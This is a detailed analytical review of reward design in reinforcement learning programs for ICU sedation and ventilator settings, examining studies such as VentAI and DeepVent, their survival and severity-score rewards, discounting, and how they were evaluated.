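Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) ran the most direct test of a sedation reward in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*. They trained two policies with the same learning method on the same MIMIC-IV records of 47,144 stays, changing only the reward. Both policies set hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The first was penalized only for pain, averaged over the stay and scaled from 0 to 1. The second also received a penalty of 10 if the patient died in intensive care or within 30 days of discharge.

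Before discounting, this gives a one-percentage-point increase in mortality the same weight as an increase in pain of a tenth of the scale throughout the stay. Discounting reduces the weight of death relative to pain, because the penalty for death comes at the end. With γ = 0.99 per hour, death counts only about 2.4 times as much as constant maximum pain, measured from the start of a ten-day stay.

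The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. As the number and severity of these illnesses rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol than the clinicians had given, while the joint policy reduced opioids and maintained propofol. Neither program was given diagnoses, so both must have relied on signs of frailty in the measurements and past treatment. The data and method were the same for both policies, so the difference in recommended treatment came from the reward.

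It is harder to establish whether the joint policy is safer. Patients whose doctors' doses were closer to the pain-only policy died slightly more often (a rank correlation of 0.119), and those whose doses were closer to the joint policy died less often (−0.316). As in the 2017 weaning study, severity of illness could explain the pattern, because the pain-only policy may recommend the doses that very ill patients usually get, and the joint policy may recommend the doses that survivors received. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe the findings as preliminary associations and plan an off-policy evaluation.

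### Rewards and sedation guidelines

The 2018 critical-care guidelines that Romero-Hernández and Camara cite favor light over deep sedation for most ventilated adults. A SAS range of 3 to 4 and a RASS range of −2 to 0 fit that advice. The 2004 simulations included BIS targets of 40 and 50, which are more usual in surgery.

| Reward | Sedation depth | Arterial pressure | Pain | Delirium | Drug dose | Death | Ventilator time or extubation |
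|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, 2004 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Prasad and colleagues, 2017 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, 2019 | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Eghbali and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
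| Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026 (joint policy) | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |

Pain scores are the only direct measure of comfort in any of these rewards, which leave out anxiety, sleep and the ability to move. Light sedation is wrong for some patients, such as those in the early stage of severe lung failure. Eghbali and colleagues excluded patients with severe respiratory failure, and Lee and colleagues excluded those who needed prolonged deep sedation from the start, so neither program had to learn when to depart from the target.

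No reward in the table combines weaning with sedation depth, pain or delirium. A reward that did would have to weight these goals against each other, for example by setting how much agitation to accept for one less day on the ventilator.

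## 2021: survival as the only reward for ventilator settings

Most of the rewards for weaning and sedation combined several goals, which their designers had to weight. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, gave their program, VentAI, only one goal. VentAI chooses tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2, and it gains 100 points if the patient survives and loses 100 if the patient dies. With a single outcome, the designers don't have to weight different harms, but a harm affects the reward only if it changes whether the patient survives.

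### Three settings over three days

The team took 11,943 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III. All lasted at least 24 hours and used volume control, a mode in which clinicians set the size of each breath. The records covered the four hours before ventilation and its first 72 hours, in four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm used 44 measurements to sort the patients' conditions into 650 states. Each of the three settings had seven ranges, for 343 combinations.

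The program therefore had to fill a table of 222,950 Q-values. The test set, about a fifth of the data, contained 36,225 decisions, so the whole dataset must have contained roughly 180,000, or fewer than one per Q-value. Since clinicians use a few combinations most of the time, most of the Q-values were probably based on little or no data.

Peine and colleagues also tested the policy on 25,086 periods of ventilation from eICU, a database covering 208 hospitals in the United States. The outcome in eICU was death in hospital, while in the Boston data it was death within 90 days.

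The VentAI study excluded patients whose doctors withdrew treatment during the recorded period. This is reasonable because a death that follows a decision to stop treatment is weak evidence about the ventilator settings. But the filter covers only the first three days, so if a family chose comfort care on day ten, the patient's death still counted as −100. The 2017 weaning study went much further and excluded everyone who died. Doing the same would have left VentAI with nothing to learn from, because its only reward was based on whether patients survived.

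### Why mortality, and what it leaves out

Peine and colleagues chose 90-day mortality because of strong evidence that lung injury from the ventilator raises the risk of death. This evidence supports counting death as one sign of injury, but not as a good measure of it, because most ventilated patients who die have other serious illnesses and many patients with injured lungs survive.

The reward has no term for time on the ventilator, successful extubation, lung injury or comfort. It is +100 both for a patient who comes off the ventilator on the third day, awake and with healthy lungs, and for one who spends five weeks on it under deep sedation and goes home too weak to climb stairs. The program also could not recommend extubation, since it had to choose a combination of settings at every step.

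Discounting may have unintentionally made time on the ventilator affect the return again. Extubation ended a period of ventilation, so a survivor extubated early would have received the +100 sooner. The main text doesn't give the discount factor, but if γ were 0.99 per step, the reward would be worth 94 at the start of a 24-hour record and 83 at the start of a 72-hour one. This 11-point gap is as large as the effect of a 5-percentage-point change in mortality. For patients who die, discounting instead favors a longer record. Time on the ventilator beyond 72 hours makes no difference.

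### Smaller breaths, more moderate PEEP, less oxygen

The paper reports how much more or less often VentAI chose each range of settings than the clinicians did, as a count and as a percentage. Dividing one by the other gives the shares in this table, which cover the Boston test set.

| Setting | Range | Clinicians | VentAI | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | 2.5–5 | 0.1% | 6.8% | +5,119% |
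| | 5–7.5 | 17.0% | 51.5% | +203% |
| | 7.5–10 | 62.0% | 30.5% | −51% |
| | 10–12.5 | 16.8% | 8.5% | −50% |
| PEEP (cmH2O) | 0–5 | 44.5% | 32.3% | −27% |
| | 5–7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | +29% |
| | 7–9 | 7.8% | 11.9% | +54% |
| | 9–11 | 5.5% | 3.0% | −45% |
| FiO2 | 50–55% | 5.1% | 12.3% | +140% |
| | Above 55% | 6.2% | 2.5% | −60% |

Most of this looks like current practice, although the Boston records, from 2001 to 2012, include many breaths well above today's limit of about 6 mL/kg. VentAI chose smaller breaths even though its reward had no term for lung injury, which is the best argument for the survival reward. But VentAI could also have favored smaller breaths because doctors moved to them over those years while survival improved for unrelated reasons. Training would then have attributed the whole improvement to the smaller breaths.

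Peine and colleagues' abstract omits the most extreme change. VentAI chose breaths of 2.5 to 5 mL/kg in about 2,450 test decisions, while clinicians chose them in about 47. Part of every breath only fills the airways, so breaths this small can let carbon dioxide build up unless the patient breathes faster. Breathing rate was not one of the three settings VentAI chose. The training data probably held fewer than 200 decisions to use such small breaths, spread over 650 states.

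A program that ignores sample size can easily end up recommending a rare treatment. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found this when they replicated a well-known sepsis program. Its design was very similar, with rewards of ±100 for survival or death at 90 days, four-hour steps and 750 clustered states. In one state, the program recommended a large dose of fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure, although the patients' measurements were nearly normal. Only six patients in the training data had received that treatment, and all six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the most common treatment.

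On the ±100 scale, the rare treatment scores 100 and the common one scores 84. But if the rare treatment had the same survival rate as the common one, there would be a 60% chance that all six of its patients survived.

### Why the settings kept changing

VentAI changed the settings more often than the clinicians throughout the 72 hours. In the two cases that the paper describes in detail, VentAI made 23 and 25 changes, while the clinicians made 16 and 5.

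The reward allows this because it has no penalty for changing settings. The program picks the combination with the highest Q-value, even if the difference is tiny. In an invented example, a patient's measurements move back and forth across the border between two states. In the first state, the Q-value is 80.0 for a tidal volume of 7 mL/kg with a PEEP of 6, and 80.3 for 6 mL/kg with a PEEP of 8. In the second, the values are 79.8 and 79.5. Each time the patient crosses the border, the program changes both settings to gain 0.3 points. That gain corresponds to 0.15 percentage points of mortality, which is too small a difference to estimate reliably from these records.

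A penalty of 0.2 for each changed setting would stop the switching. The program would need the previous settings as input, and the team would have to accept that avoiding one change is worth a 0.1-percentage-point increase in mortality. A survival-only reward avoids that judgement by not penalising changes at all, which is hard to defend because staff have to make each adjustment and check how the patient responds, and they learn little about a setting that lasts only four hours.

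Peine and colleagues present the frequent changes as an advantage. They argue that clinicians adjust ventilators too seldom, and cite an animal study in which varying the size and rate of breaths affected lung function. Both points may be right, but neither shows that these changes helped. Some probably followed real changes in the patient and others probably followed a rounding difference between two clusters, but the counts do not separate the two.

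Another solution is to limit the actions. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, let their policy change PEEP or FiO2 by only one step at a time, because large changes could harm unstable patients.

### From returns to deaths

Because the reward has only two values, an average return converts directly into a death rate. If a share m of patients die and there is no discounting,

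return = 100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m = 100 − 200m

so m = (100 − return) / 200. The table applies this to the paper's estimates and, in the other direction, to the recorded deaths.

| | Return | Mortality |
|---|---|---|
| VentAI, Boston (abstract) | 83.3 | 8.4% |
| VentAI, eICU (abstract) | 84.1 | 8.0% |
| Best VentAI policy, Boston validation set | 93.64 | 3.2% |
| Best VentAI policy, Boston test set | 91.98 | 4.0% |
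| Clinicians, from the learned model | 51.1 | 24.5% |
| Clinicians, from observed behavior | about 71 | 14.5% |
| Recorded deaths within 90 days, Boston | 68.4 | 15.8% |
| Recorded deaths in hospital, eICU | 73.6 | 13.2% |

The abstract compares returns of 51.1 and 83.3, a difference that would mean cutting mortality from about 24% to 8%. But 15.8% of the Boston patients died, so the clinicians' real return was about 68. A return of 51.1 implies over 50% more deaths than occurred.

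The paper has two baselines for the clinicians. The lower one, 51.1, comes from a model that learned the value of the clinicians' decisions by a form of Q-learning. Peine and colleagues give the higher one only indirectly, by reporting that their best policy improved on "observable clinician behavior" by 22.6% in validation and 20.9% in testing. These percentages are differences in points, since Peine and colleagues also describe the 42.5-point gap between 93.64 and 51.1 as an improvement of 42.6%. Subtracting 22.6 from the policy's validation score of 93.64, or 20.9 from its test score of 91.98, gives about 71, close to what the recorded deaths imply.

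The higher baseline is better because deaths among the clinicians' patients can be counted without a model. Against that baseline, VentAI's score of 83.3 would correspond to a reduction in mortality of about 6 percentage points instead of 16. The apparent gain on eICU shrinks even more, from 33 points to 10.5, or about 5 percentage points of mortality. The abstract compares 84.1 with the same 51.1, which came from Boston patients, but eICU's own death rate gives a baseline of 73.6.

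Discounting could explain the low baseline, but it would make VentAI's score harder to explain. The test records average about 15 steps, and with γ = 0.98, a return of 68 at the end of a record that long is worth about 51 at the start. Even if every patient survived, no policy could score above 74 on such a record. VentAI could score 83 or 92 only if its estimate came mostly from shorter records.

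That is possible, because Peine and colleagues scored VentAI by weighted importance sampling, which counts only patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy. Given the differences in tidal volume alone, VentAI and the clinicians agreed on at most 58% of test decisions. If they agreed at that rate independently at every step, fewer than one of the 2,443 test records would match for 15 steps on average. Agreement must have varied between patients, so a few records probably did match, and short ones had the best chance. The main text does not report an effective sample size. Lee and colleagues used the same method in the dexmedetomidine study, and their effective sample size was tiny in a second dataset too, at 8 of 274 patients.

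The team also chose its final policy from 500 candidates by taking the one with the highest lower confidence bound. This guards against picking a candidate with a very uncertain estimate, but the chosen policy's estimate will usually still be somewhat inflated by chance.

Peine and colleagues warn that it is "inaccurate to estimate the exact risk of 90-day mortality" from the return, because the program is designed to maximize survival and mortality under its policy might differ from what was observed. They also acknowledge that the effect is large and expect a smaller one in newer data because practice has improved. Yet they plot return against mortality risk, provide a conversion between the two in their supplement, and call "the reduction in mortality on the test dataset" clear evidence that the algorithm is approaching the best policy. No reduction was observed, since no patient in that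 dataset received VentAI's treatment.

### Two patients who died

The paper illustrates VentAI's individualized approach with two men. One was 46, had end-stage kidney disease and needed ventilation when his breathing failed. The other was 82 and needed it in a cardiac surgery unit because of fluid around his lungs. Both died within 90 days, so each had a recorded return of −100. Under VentAI's settings, the model estimated their returns at +96 and +98.

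Without discounting, those scores correspond to a 2% and a 1% chance of dying. The study's patients had a median age of 67, and 15.8% of them died. It is very unlikely that better settings over three days would have made an 82-year-old man with failing lungs one of the patients least likely to die in the unit. The scores are the model's predictions rather than measurements, because nobody treated the men that way.

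Ji and colleagues treat predictions like these as a warning. They look for patients who did badly but whom the model predicts would do well under its own policy, then read their medical notes. One of their sepsis patients had collapsed and had a large mass in the right lung, which turned out to be stage IIIA lung cancer. He moved to comfort care twelve days after the model's data ended and died soon afterwards. The model had no information about the cancer, and in all five of its simulations he survived for 90 days, although the recommended treatment was only modest amounts of fluids and blood-pressure drugs.

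The two men in the VentAI paper may also have died of something the program had no data on. Their deaths do not prove it wrong about ventilation, since some patients would die even under a perfect policy. But the model estimated that both men were almost certain to live, so its estimates for other patients need checking too. The average return is calculated from such estimates or from the few records that happen to agree with the policy.

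### Can a few hours of settings explain a death weeks later?

The trials of smaller breaths showed that ventilator settings can affect survival weeks later. Those trials randomly assigned patients to strategies that doctors kept up for days, whereas VentAI has to compare single four-hour decisions made for patients who differed in many other ways.

Chance alone makes it difficult to tell which of two settings is better. When 15.8% of patients die, the standard deviation of a single patient's return is 73 points. A setting that lowered mortality by one percentage point would raise the average return by 2 points. More than 10,000 patients in the same state would have to receive each setting for that difference to be twice its standard error. An effect of five percentage points would be remarkable for one four-hour decision, and it would still require about 425 patients per setting.

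However, because every step before the last has a reward of zero, Q-learning usually values a decision by which state the patient enters next and how other patients in that state fared, rather than by comparing final outcomes directly. This reduces the noise but can hide delayed harm. Suppose large breaths inflame a patient's lungs tonight and her blood gases worsen only tomorrow. If in four hours she is in the same state as a patient who received small breaths, the program gives both decisions the same value, whatever happens to each patient later. Peine and colleagues say that including pressures in the lungs could improve the description of patients, and those pressures might have shown the injury sooner.

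Stopping at 72 hours adds another problem. If a patient is still on the ventilator at that point, the last recorded step is assigned the outcome from up to 90 days later, as though treatment had ended there. Everything that happened in between, including pneumonia, a second operation or a decision to stop treatment, can therefore affect the reward for the first three days.

The sepsis replication shows how this can cause errors. Its records stopped after 20 steps, also with the 90-day outcome attached. The states did not include elapsed time, so the program could not learn that many records ended at step 20 only because of the cut-off. It spread those endings over earlier steps and predicted that patients would leave intensive care much too soon. Among simulated patients who left and survived, 52.8% were still receiving blood-pressure drugs in their last four hours, compared with 4.9% in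 the training records. VentAI has the same kind of cut-off, so it could have learned that a very ill patient might soon go home.

A reward function can lessen the problem of distant deaths by giving them less weight. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, the appendix to Roggeveen and colleagues' study, sets the penalty at 300 for a death in intensive care within 72 hours, 200 for one between three and seven days, and 100 for one between seven and 28 days. It seems sensible to attribute early deaths more strongly to early settings, but the scheme also cuts the penalty by 200 points when a death is delayed from the second day to the eighth, whether or not the patient benefited from the extra days.

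### Rewards closer to lung injury

Peine and colleagues suggest that a more specific reward, such as one based on the risk of lung injury, might link ventilator settings more directly to their effects, but they do not propose a formula for one.

Later researchers have criticized the survival reward on similar grounds. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) objected that mortality also depends on the underlying disease and other illnesses. They found that Q-values trained on a ±100 survival reward had almost no correlation with keeping patients' measurements in safe ranges. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) kept survival as the main goal but added a severity score, because programs tend to learn poorly from a single reward given at the end.

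In their matching-based ventilation study, Lee and colleagues selected MIMIC-III patients by criteria similar to VentAI's but dropped death from the reward. Their formula for each four-hour step is

reward = rise in SpO2 − α (if tidal volume is 10 mL/kg or more) − β (if FiO2 is 60% or more)

The first term is zero if SpO2 is 95% or higher before or after the step, so the program gains nothing from giving more oxygen than the patient needs. The settings now carry an immediate penalty, so the program no longer has to trace a death back to them. The constants α and β again determine how many percentage points of SpO2 justify four hours of large breaths. The team chose them by cross-validation, a statistical procedure that cannot determine how much lung injury a patient should risk for more oxygen.

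Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to what the VentAI team suggested. They are a different group from the one that inferred the weaning weights, and include Andreas Schuppert, a co-author of the VentAI paper. They argue that earlier work relied too heavily on mortality and so missed early lung injury. Their reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, with smaller rewards along the way for improvements in a severity score and in driving pressure, the difference between the peak pressure and PEEP in the pressure-controlled mode they studied. The driving-pressure term is

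0.5 × (driving pressure now − driving pressure at the next step) / highest driving pressure in the data

Apart from discounting, these rewards add up to the total fall in driving pressure over the record. If the highest value in the data were 40 cmH2O, a lasting fall of 5 would earn 0.06, as much as lowering the risk of death by about three percentage points. Because the formula rewards only changes, this term gives zero both to a patient who stays at a dangerously high pressure for three days and to one who stays at a safe pressure. The reward still does not directly penalize time spent under high pressure.

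Yu and colleagues also tested their policies on 98 simulated patients, a check that VentAI never had. One standard method scored 0.79 by fitted Q evaluation, well above the clinicians' 0.46, but in the simulator it kept oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure within safe limits only 35% of the time, compared with 44% for the clinicians. Yu and colleagues' own method scored 0.87 and stayed within the limits 48% of the time. They do not report a version without the driving-pressure term, so the improvement may have come from the learning method rather than the reward.

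Wiki Journal Club's *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, a summary for clinicians, reports that no comparable test of VentAI on patients has followed. It criticizes the paper for not clearly reporting the mortality comparison and notes that no guideline had adopted the results by March 2025. Peine and five co-authors, who declared that they had co-founded Clinomic GmbH, had called for a prospective comparison with a control group.

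## 2022: adding a severity score to the survival reward

VentAI's reward was zero until the end of a record, when the program gained or lost 100 points. A team at McGill University kept the task and the outcome but added a small reward at every step for changes in how ill the patient was. They presented their program, DeepVent, in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 preprint that became a conference paper in 2023.

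Like VentAI, DeepVent learned from MIMIC-III records of the first 72 hours of ventilation and chose one of 343 combinations of tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2 every four hours. It fed 36 measurements directly into a neural network instead of sorting patients into clusters. Its terminal reward was +1 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −1 if not, which is VentAI's reward divided by 100. At every other step the reward was the change in a severity score, divided by the score's full range.

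### A severity score without the ventilator's dials

The score is a shortened version of APACHE II, which doctors use to estimate an intensive-care patient's risk of death. It adds points for each measurement outside its healthy range, so a higher score means a sicker patient. The team dropped hematocrit, a measure of red blood cells, because too many values were missing. They also dropped FiO2 and respiratory rate because they could have favored settings that merely looked normal. A patient short of oxygen may need a high FiO2 for a while, and the reward should not penalize the program for providing it.

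Under the standard APACHE II rules, a program could lower a patient's score and collect the reward by reducing FiO2 slightly, even if her lungs were no better. When FiO2 is 50% or more, the points for oxygen depend on the gap between the oxygen pressure in the air sacs and in arterial blood. Below 50%, they depend only on the arterial pressure. A patient with an arterial oxygen pressure of 75 mmHg and normal carbon dioxide gets two points at an FiO2 of 50%. At 48% she gets none, even if her oxygen pressure falls to 72 mmHg.

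Other severity scores have the same weakness. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates circulation partly by the dose of blood-pressure drugs. A sepsis program that sets that dose can improve the score by withholding the drugs. Yu and colleagues' 2026 ventilation reward includes driving pressure, which their program largely controls through PEEP and inspiratory pressure. Lower driving pressure is a sensible goal, but the program can earn that reward even when the patient gets too little air. In their simulator tests, Yu and colleagues counted lower driving pressure only when oxygen and carbon dioxide were acceptable, but they did not include that condition in the reward.

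Removing FiO2 from DeepVent's score also removed its measure of oxygenation. The nine remaining variables are temperature, mean blood pressure, heart rate, arterial pH, sodium, potassium, creatinine, white cell count and level of consciousness. Arterial pH partly reflects carbon dioxide, but a fall in oxygen does not lower the reward until one of these variables gets worse. This could bias the choice of PEEP, because the score counts a drop in blood pressure caused by high PEEP but not the rise in oxygen it is used to achieve. *Deep Conservative Reinforcement Learning for Personalization of Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues), an earlier account of DeepVent, links high PEEP to impaired circulation.

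Treatments that DeepVent does not choose can also change the score. If the team scored the nine variables in the standard way, the total runs from 0 to 44, and level of consciousness accounts for 12 of those points. If a nurse pauses sedation and the patient wakes up enough to lower the score by 8 points, the intended reward credits 8/44, or about 0.18, to the ventilator settings in use at the time.

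### The sign of the change

The printed formula for the intermediate reward is

reward = (new score − old score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

As printed, the formula rewards deterioration. It gives −0.11 when a patient improves from 20 points to 15, and +0.11 when she gets worse, from 15 to 20. The terms are in this order in both the 2022 preprint and the 2023 conference version.

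The team clearly intended the opposite, since they describe the reward as encouraging continuous improvement. Later ventilation studies that borrowed the reward write it as the old score minus the new one. A 2026 sepsis study, *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, keeps new minus old for its SOFA term but multiplies it by −0.125, so a rising score lowers the reward.

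The program may use the correct sign even though the paper misprints it. Confirming which sign DeepVent used requires checking the code, which the team released. The calculations below use the intended sign.

### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewards for progress can distract a program from the outcome. Researchers found early on that programs would keep returning to a place where they had earned a bonus, as long as leaving it carried no penalty. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a type of bonus that avoids this problem, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

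F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A program that moves to a state with a higher potential gains a bonus, and it pays the bonus back when it leaves. Over a record of N steps, all the potentials in between cancel, and the bonuses change the return by

γᴺ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the potential has to be zero wherever a record ends, because the program's actions affect the last state, though not the first. In the paper's counterexample, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, entering the first earns 900 and entering the second earns 109, so the bonus makes the worse ending score higher. A record that stops at a fixed time, such as 72 hours, can end in almost any state, so the requirement applies to all of them.

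Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the condition is necessary in a limited sense. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change that doesn't meet the condition can produce a worse policy in at least one problem, though it may be harmless in others.

DeepVent's severity term resembles a potential-based bonus whose potential is the negative of the severity score divided by the score's range. It does not meet the condition for such a bonus, because the formula does not multiply the new score by γ and because the ±1 replaces the severity term at the last step, so the accumulated potential is never subtracted from the total reward.

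The missing γ can change which treatment looks best. In an invented example, one patient's score stays at 20 for two steps, while another's falls to 10 after the first step and returns to 20 after the second. This table gives the total reward from each type of bonus, with γ = 0.75 and a range of 44.

| Course of the score | DeepVent's severity term | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0.199 |
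| 20, 10, 20 | 0.057 | 0.199 |

With a potential-based bonus, the temporary improvement would not change the total discounted reward. DeepVent's term adds 0.227 for the improvement and, because of discounting, subtracts only three quarters of that when the score worsens four hours later, leaving a net gain of 0.057. With the sign as printed, a score that rose from 20 to 30 and fell back would produce the same gain.

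Rewarding four hours of improvement may be reasonable. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *medR* that keeping the best policy unchanged is useful only if the original reward, in their case mortality, already defines ideal care. They use language models to write rewards for ventilation, sepsis and dialysis. They keep the potential-based form but subtract a penalty for intensive treatment, deliberately giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A team that does this has decided that something besides survival matters and must then specify how much. The DeepVent paper presents the severity term as a remedy for sparse rewards and does not discuss how to weigh severity points against survival.

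### The discount factor sets the exchange rate

That exchange rate depends mostly on γ. The team tried five values between 0.25 and 0.99 and chose 0.75, but didn't say what measure they used to compare them. With four-hour steps, a γ of 0.75 reduces the weight of a reward one day ahead to 18%.

A full record has 18 steps, so the survival reward comes 17 steps after the first decision and is discounted to 0.75¹⁷, or 0.75%, of its value. The gap in reward between certain survival and certain death is therefore 2 at the end of the record but 0.015 at the start. The last column of this table gives the fall in severity, lasting one step, that would be worth as much as the 0.015 gap.

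| Discount factor | Survival reward left at the first decision | Equivalent one-step fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 84% | More than the whole scale |
| 0.9 | 17% | More than the whole scale |
| 0.75 | 0.75% | 2.6 points |
| 0.5 | 0.0008% | 0.001 points |

Small changes can lower the severity score by three points. Under the standard rules, a drop in heart rate from 112 to 108 and in temperature from 38.6 to 38.4 °C is enough. If DeepVent's first settings produced that change for four hours, they would receive a larger reward than settings that turned certain death into certain survival. Survival carries more weight later in the record and counts in full at the last decision.

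The example also depends on thresholds, since a fall in heart rate from 138 to 112 would earn no reward. *TECM* (2025), a study of heparin for sepsis after surgery, criticizes SOFA for the same reason. Platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1 point, while a count of 99 scores 2. The study replaces each step in the score with a smooth curve, so similar patients get similar scores.

Discounting would be much less harmful if survival were the only reward. Among records of equal length, γ shrinks every outcome by the same factor, so the best policy still maximizes survival. The network would still have to detect differences smaller than 0.015 at the first decision, which ordinary estimation error could easily hide. Adding the severity term makes the problem worse, because rewards in the next few hours keep most of their size while the survival reward shrinks to almost nothing.

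In the 2021 sedation study, the researchers also chose γ by performance and settled on 0.001. Choosing γ this way treats it as a technical setting, although it determines whether the policy is optimized for the next few hours or the next 90 days.

### A physician value that does not fit

The team calculated the value of the physicians' decisions directly from the records, leaving out the severity rewards. They describe this value as a discounted return and report it as 0.502. That number is hard to explain with γ = 0.75, because a patient who survived a full 72-hour record would contribute only 0.0075. Even if every patient survived and all records had the same length, a value of 0.502 would require records of no more than three steps. Under the same assumptions, DeepVent's estimated value of 0.743 would require records of no more than two steps.

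The evaluation more likely used little or no discounting. An undiscounted average of 0.502 would mean that 24.9% of patients died within 90 days. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024) reused the DeepVent reward on 29,270 patients from MIMIC-IV, also with γ = 0.75. They matched their physicians' value of 0.491 to a survival rate of 74.9%, which gives an undiscounted average of 0.498. Their records averaged about eight steps, and with γ = 0.75 a survivor with a record that long would contribute only 0.13 to a discounted average.

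If this is right, the team trained DeepVent mainly to improve patients' condition over the next few hours, then scored it on survival. The survival score is more relevant than a short-term score to readers who care about survival, but it does not measure how well DeepVent achieved the goal it was trained on.

The mismatch also weakens a safety check. The team treated any estimated value above 1 as an overestimate, because 1 is the highest possible return without severity rewards. That limit is right without discounting, but with γ = 0.75 the highest possible return at the start of a full record is 0.0075, so an estimate there could be a hundred times too high and still pass.

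### A small effect from the score

The team trained DeepVent with and without the severity term and compared the two by fitted Q evaluation, using only the survival reward. They also tested a network that imitated the doctors. The mortality column assumes no discounting.

| Policy | Estimated value | Implied mortality | Value in the earlier account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 | 24.9% | 0.502 |
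| Imitation of physicians | 0.572 | 21.4% | – |
| DeepVent without the severity term | 0.729 | 13.6% | 0.762 |
| DeepVent with the severity term | 0.743 | 12.9% | 0.797 |

The severity term raised the estimate by 0.014, or about 0.7 percentage points of mortality. The difference looks real given the standard errors of 0.002 and 0.005. But these come from repeated runs, so they would not reflect an error that affects every run in the same way.

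The imitation policy's score suggests that such an error could be larger than the effect. A perfect copy of the doctors should score 0.502, but the imitation policy scored 0.572, a difference five times the effect of the severity term. Part of the difference could be real, because a policy that always picks the doctors' most likely choice may avoid some of their occasional mistakes. The rest would be error from the evaluation method, which the team used for the imitation policy and DeepVent but not for the physicians.

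The estimates also changed between the two accounts of DeepVent. Without the severity term, both used the same reward, but the estimated value fell from 0.762 in the earlier account to 0.729 in the later one. The effect of adding the term fell from 0.035 to 0.014. These two effects are not directly comparable, because the earlier account does not mention removing FiO2 or respiratory rate from the score, and its program used respiratory rate as an input.

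The team did not publish the settings chosen by the version without the severity term, so their results cannot show whether the term changed PEEP or tidal volume. A 2026 study in a simulated intensive care unit tested the removal of intermediate rewards more directly.

### A large effect from the algorithm

The choice of learning method had a much more visible effect when the team compared two methods on the same task. Double DQN is a form of Q-learning in which one neural network picks the best next action and another estimates its value. This separation reduces overestimation of Q-values, but some remains, especially for actions that rarely appear in the records.

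Conservative Q-Learning, which DeepVent uses, adds a term to the training objective:

penalty = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action)

The sum runs over all 343 actions. To reduce the penalty, the program lowers the Q-values of all actions, the highest ones most, and raises the Q-value of the action the doctors took. If a rare action gets a high Q-value by extrapolation, the penalty lowers that value unless the records repeatedly support it. A weight, 0.1 in DeepVent, sets how much the penalty counts relative to fitting the rewards.

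Double DQN recommended PEEP levels of up to 15 cmH2O, which doctors rarely used, and often chose tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, far above the 4 to 8 mL/kg the team cites as the usual optimum. DeepVent mostly chose a PEEP of 0 to 5 cmH2O and a tidal volume of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg. Like the doctors, it often set FiO2 at 35 to 50% or above 55%. Double DQN's average estimated value was above 1, which is impossible for a survival reward. This average was even higher for patients with an unusual measurement at the start of ventilation, while DeepVent's barely changed.

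The team concludes that DeepVent makes safe recommendations, and they are clearly safer than Double DQN's. Most of the improvement came from the conservative penalty, which favors whatever doctors usually did. The survival reward did not make the recommendations safe, since Double DQN learned from it too and recommended dangerous breaths. The penalty's weight sets how strongly the program imitates doctors, as ε did in the 2020 weaning study. If doctors habitually used breaths that were too large, the penalty would favor those as well.

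The simulator tests by Yu and colleagues suggest the same. DeepVent's method, one of the standard methods they tested, had a high estimated value but stayed within their safety limits only 35% of the time. Double DQN stayed within them 22% of the time. Another method that stays close to the records did so 42% of the time, although fitted Q evaluation had ranked it below DeepVent's.

### Two survival rewards and two views of PEEP

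VentAI and DeepVent had nearly the same survival reward, controlled the same three settings and used records from the same hospital, but their PEEP recommendations differed. Peine and colleagues reported that VentAI chose levels of 5 to 9 cmH2O more often than clinicians did, while DeepVent mostly recommended levels of 0 to 5. Each team defended its program's choices as clinically sensible.

Some of the contrast could come from how the teams classified a PEEP of exactly 5. Doctors commonly start at that value, which falls on the border between the two lowest ranges, and the teams may have put it in different ones. That could change how many decisions fall in each range, but it would not explain why VentAI chose the lowest range less often than the clinicians in its own data.

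The studies differed in other ways too. VentAI used a table of Q-values without a conservative penalty, and its patients all had volume-controlled ventilation. DeepVent's reward included the severity term, which counts the effect of PEEP on blood pressure but not on oxygen. Comparing the two studies does not show which difference was responsible. Eghbali and colleagues' later program also tended to recommend a PEEP of 0 to 5, but it used DeepVent's reward and was restricted to choices that doctors were likely to make.

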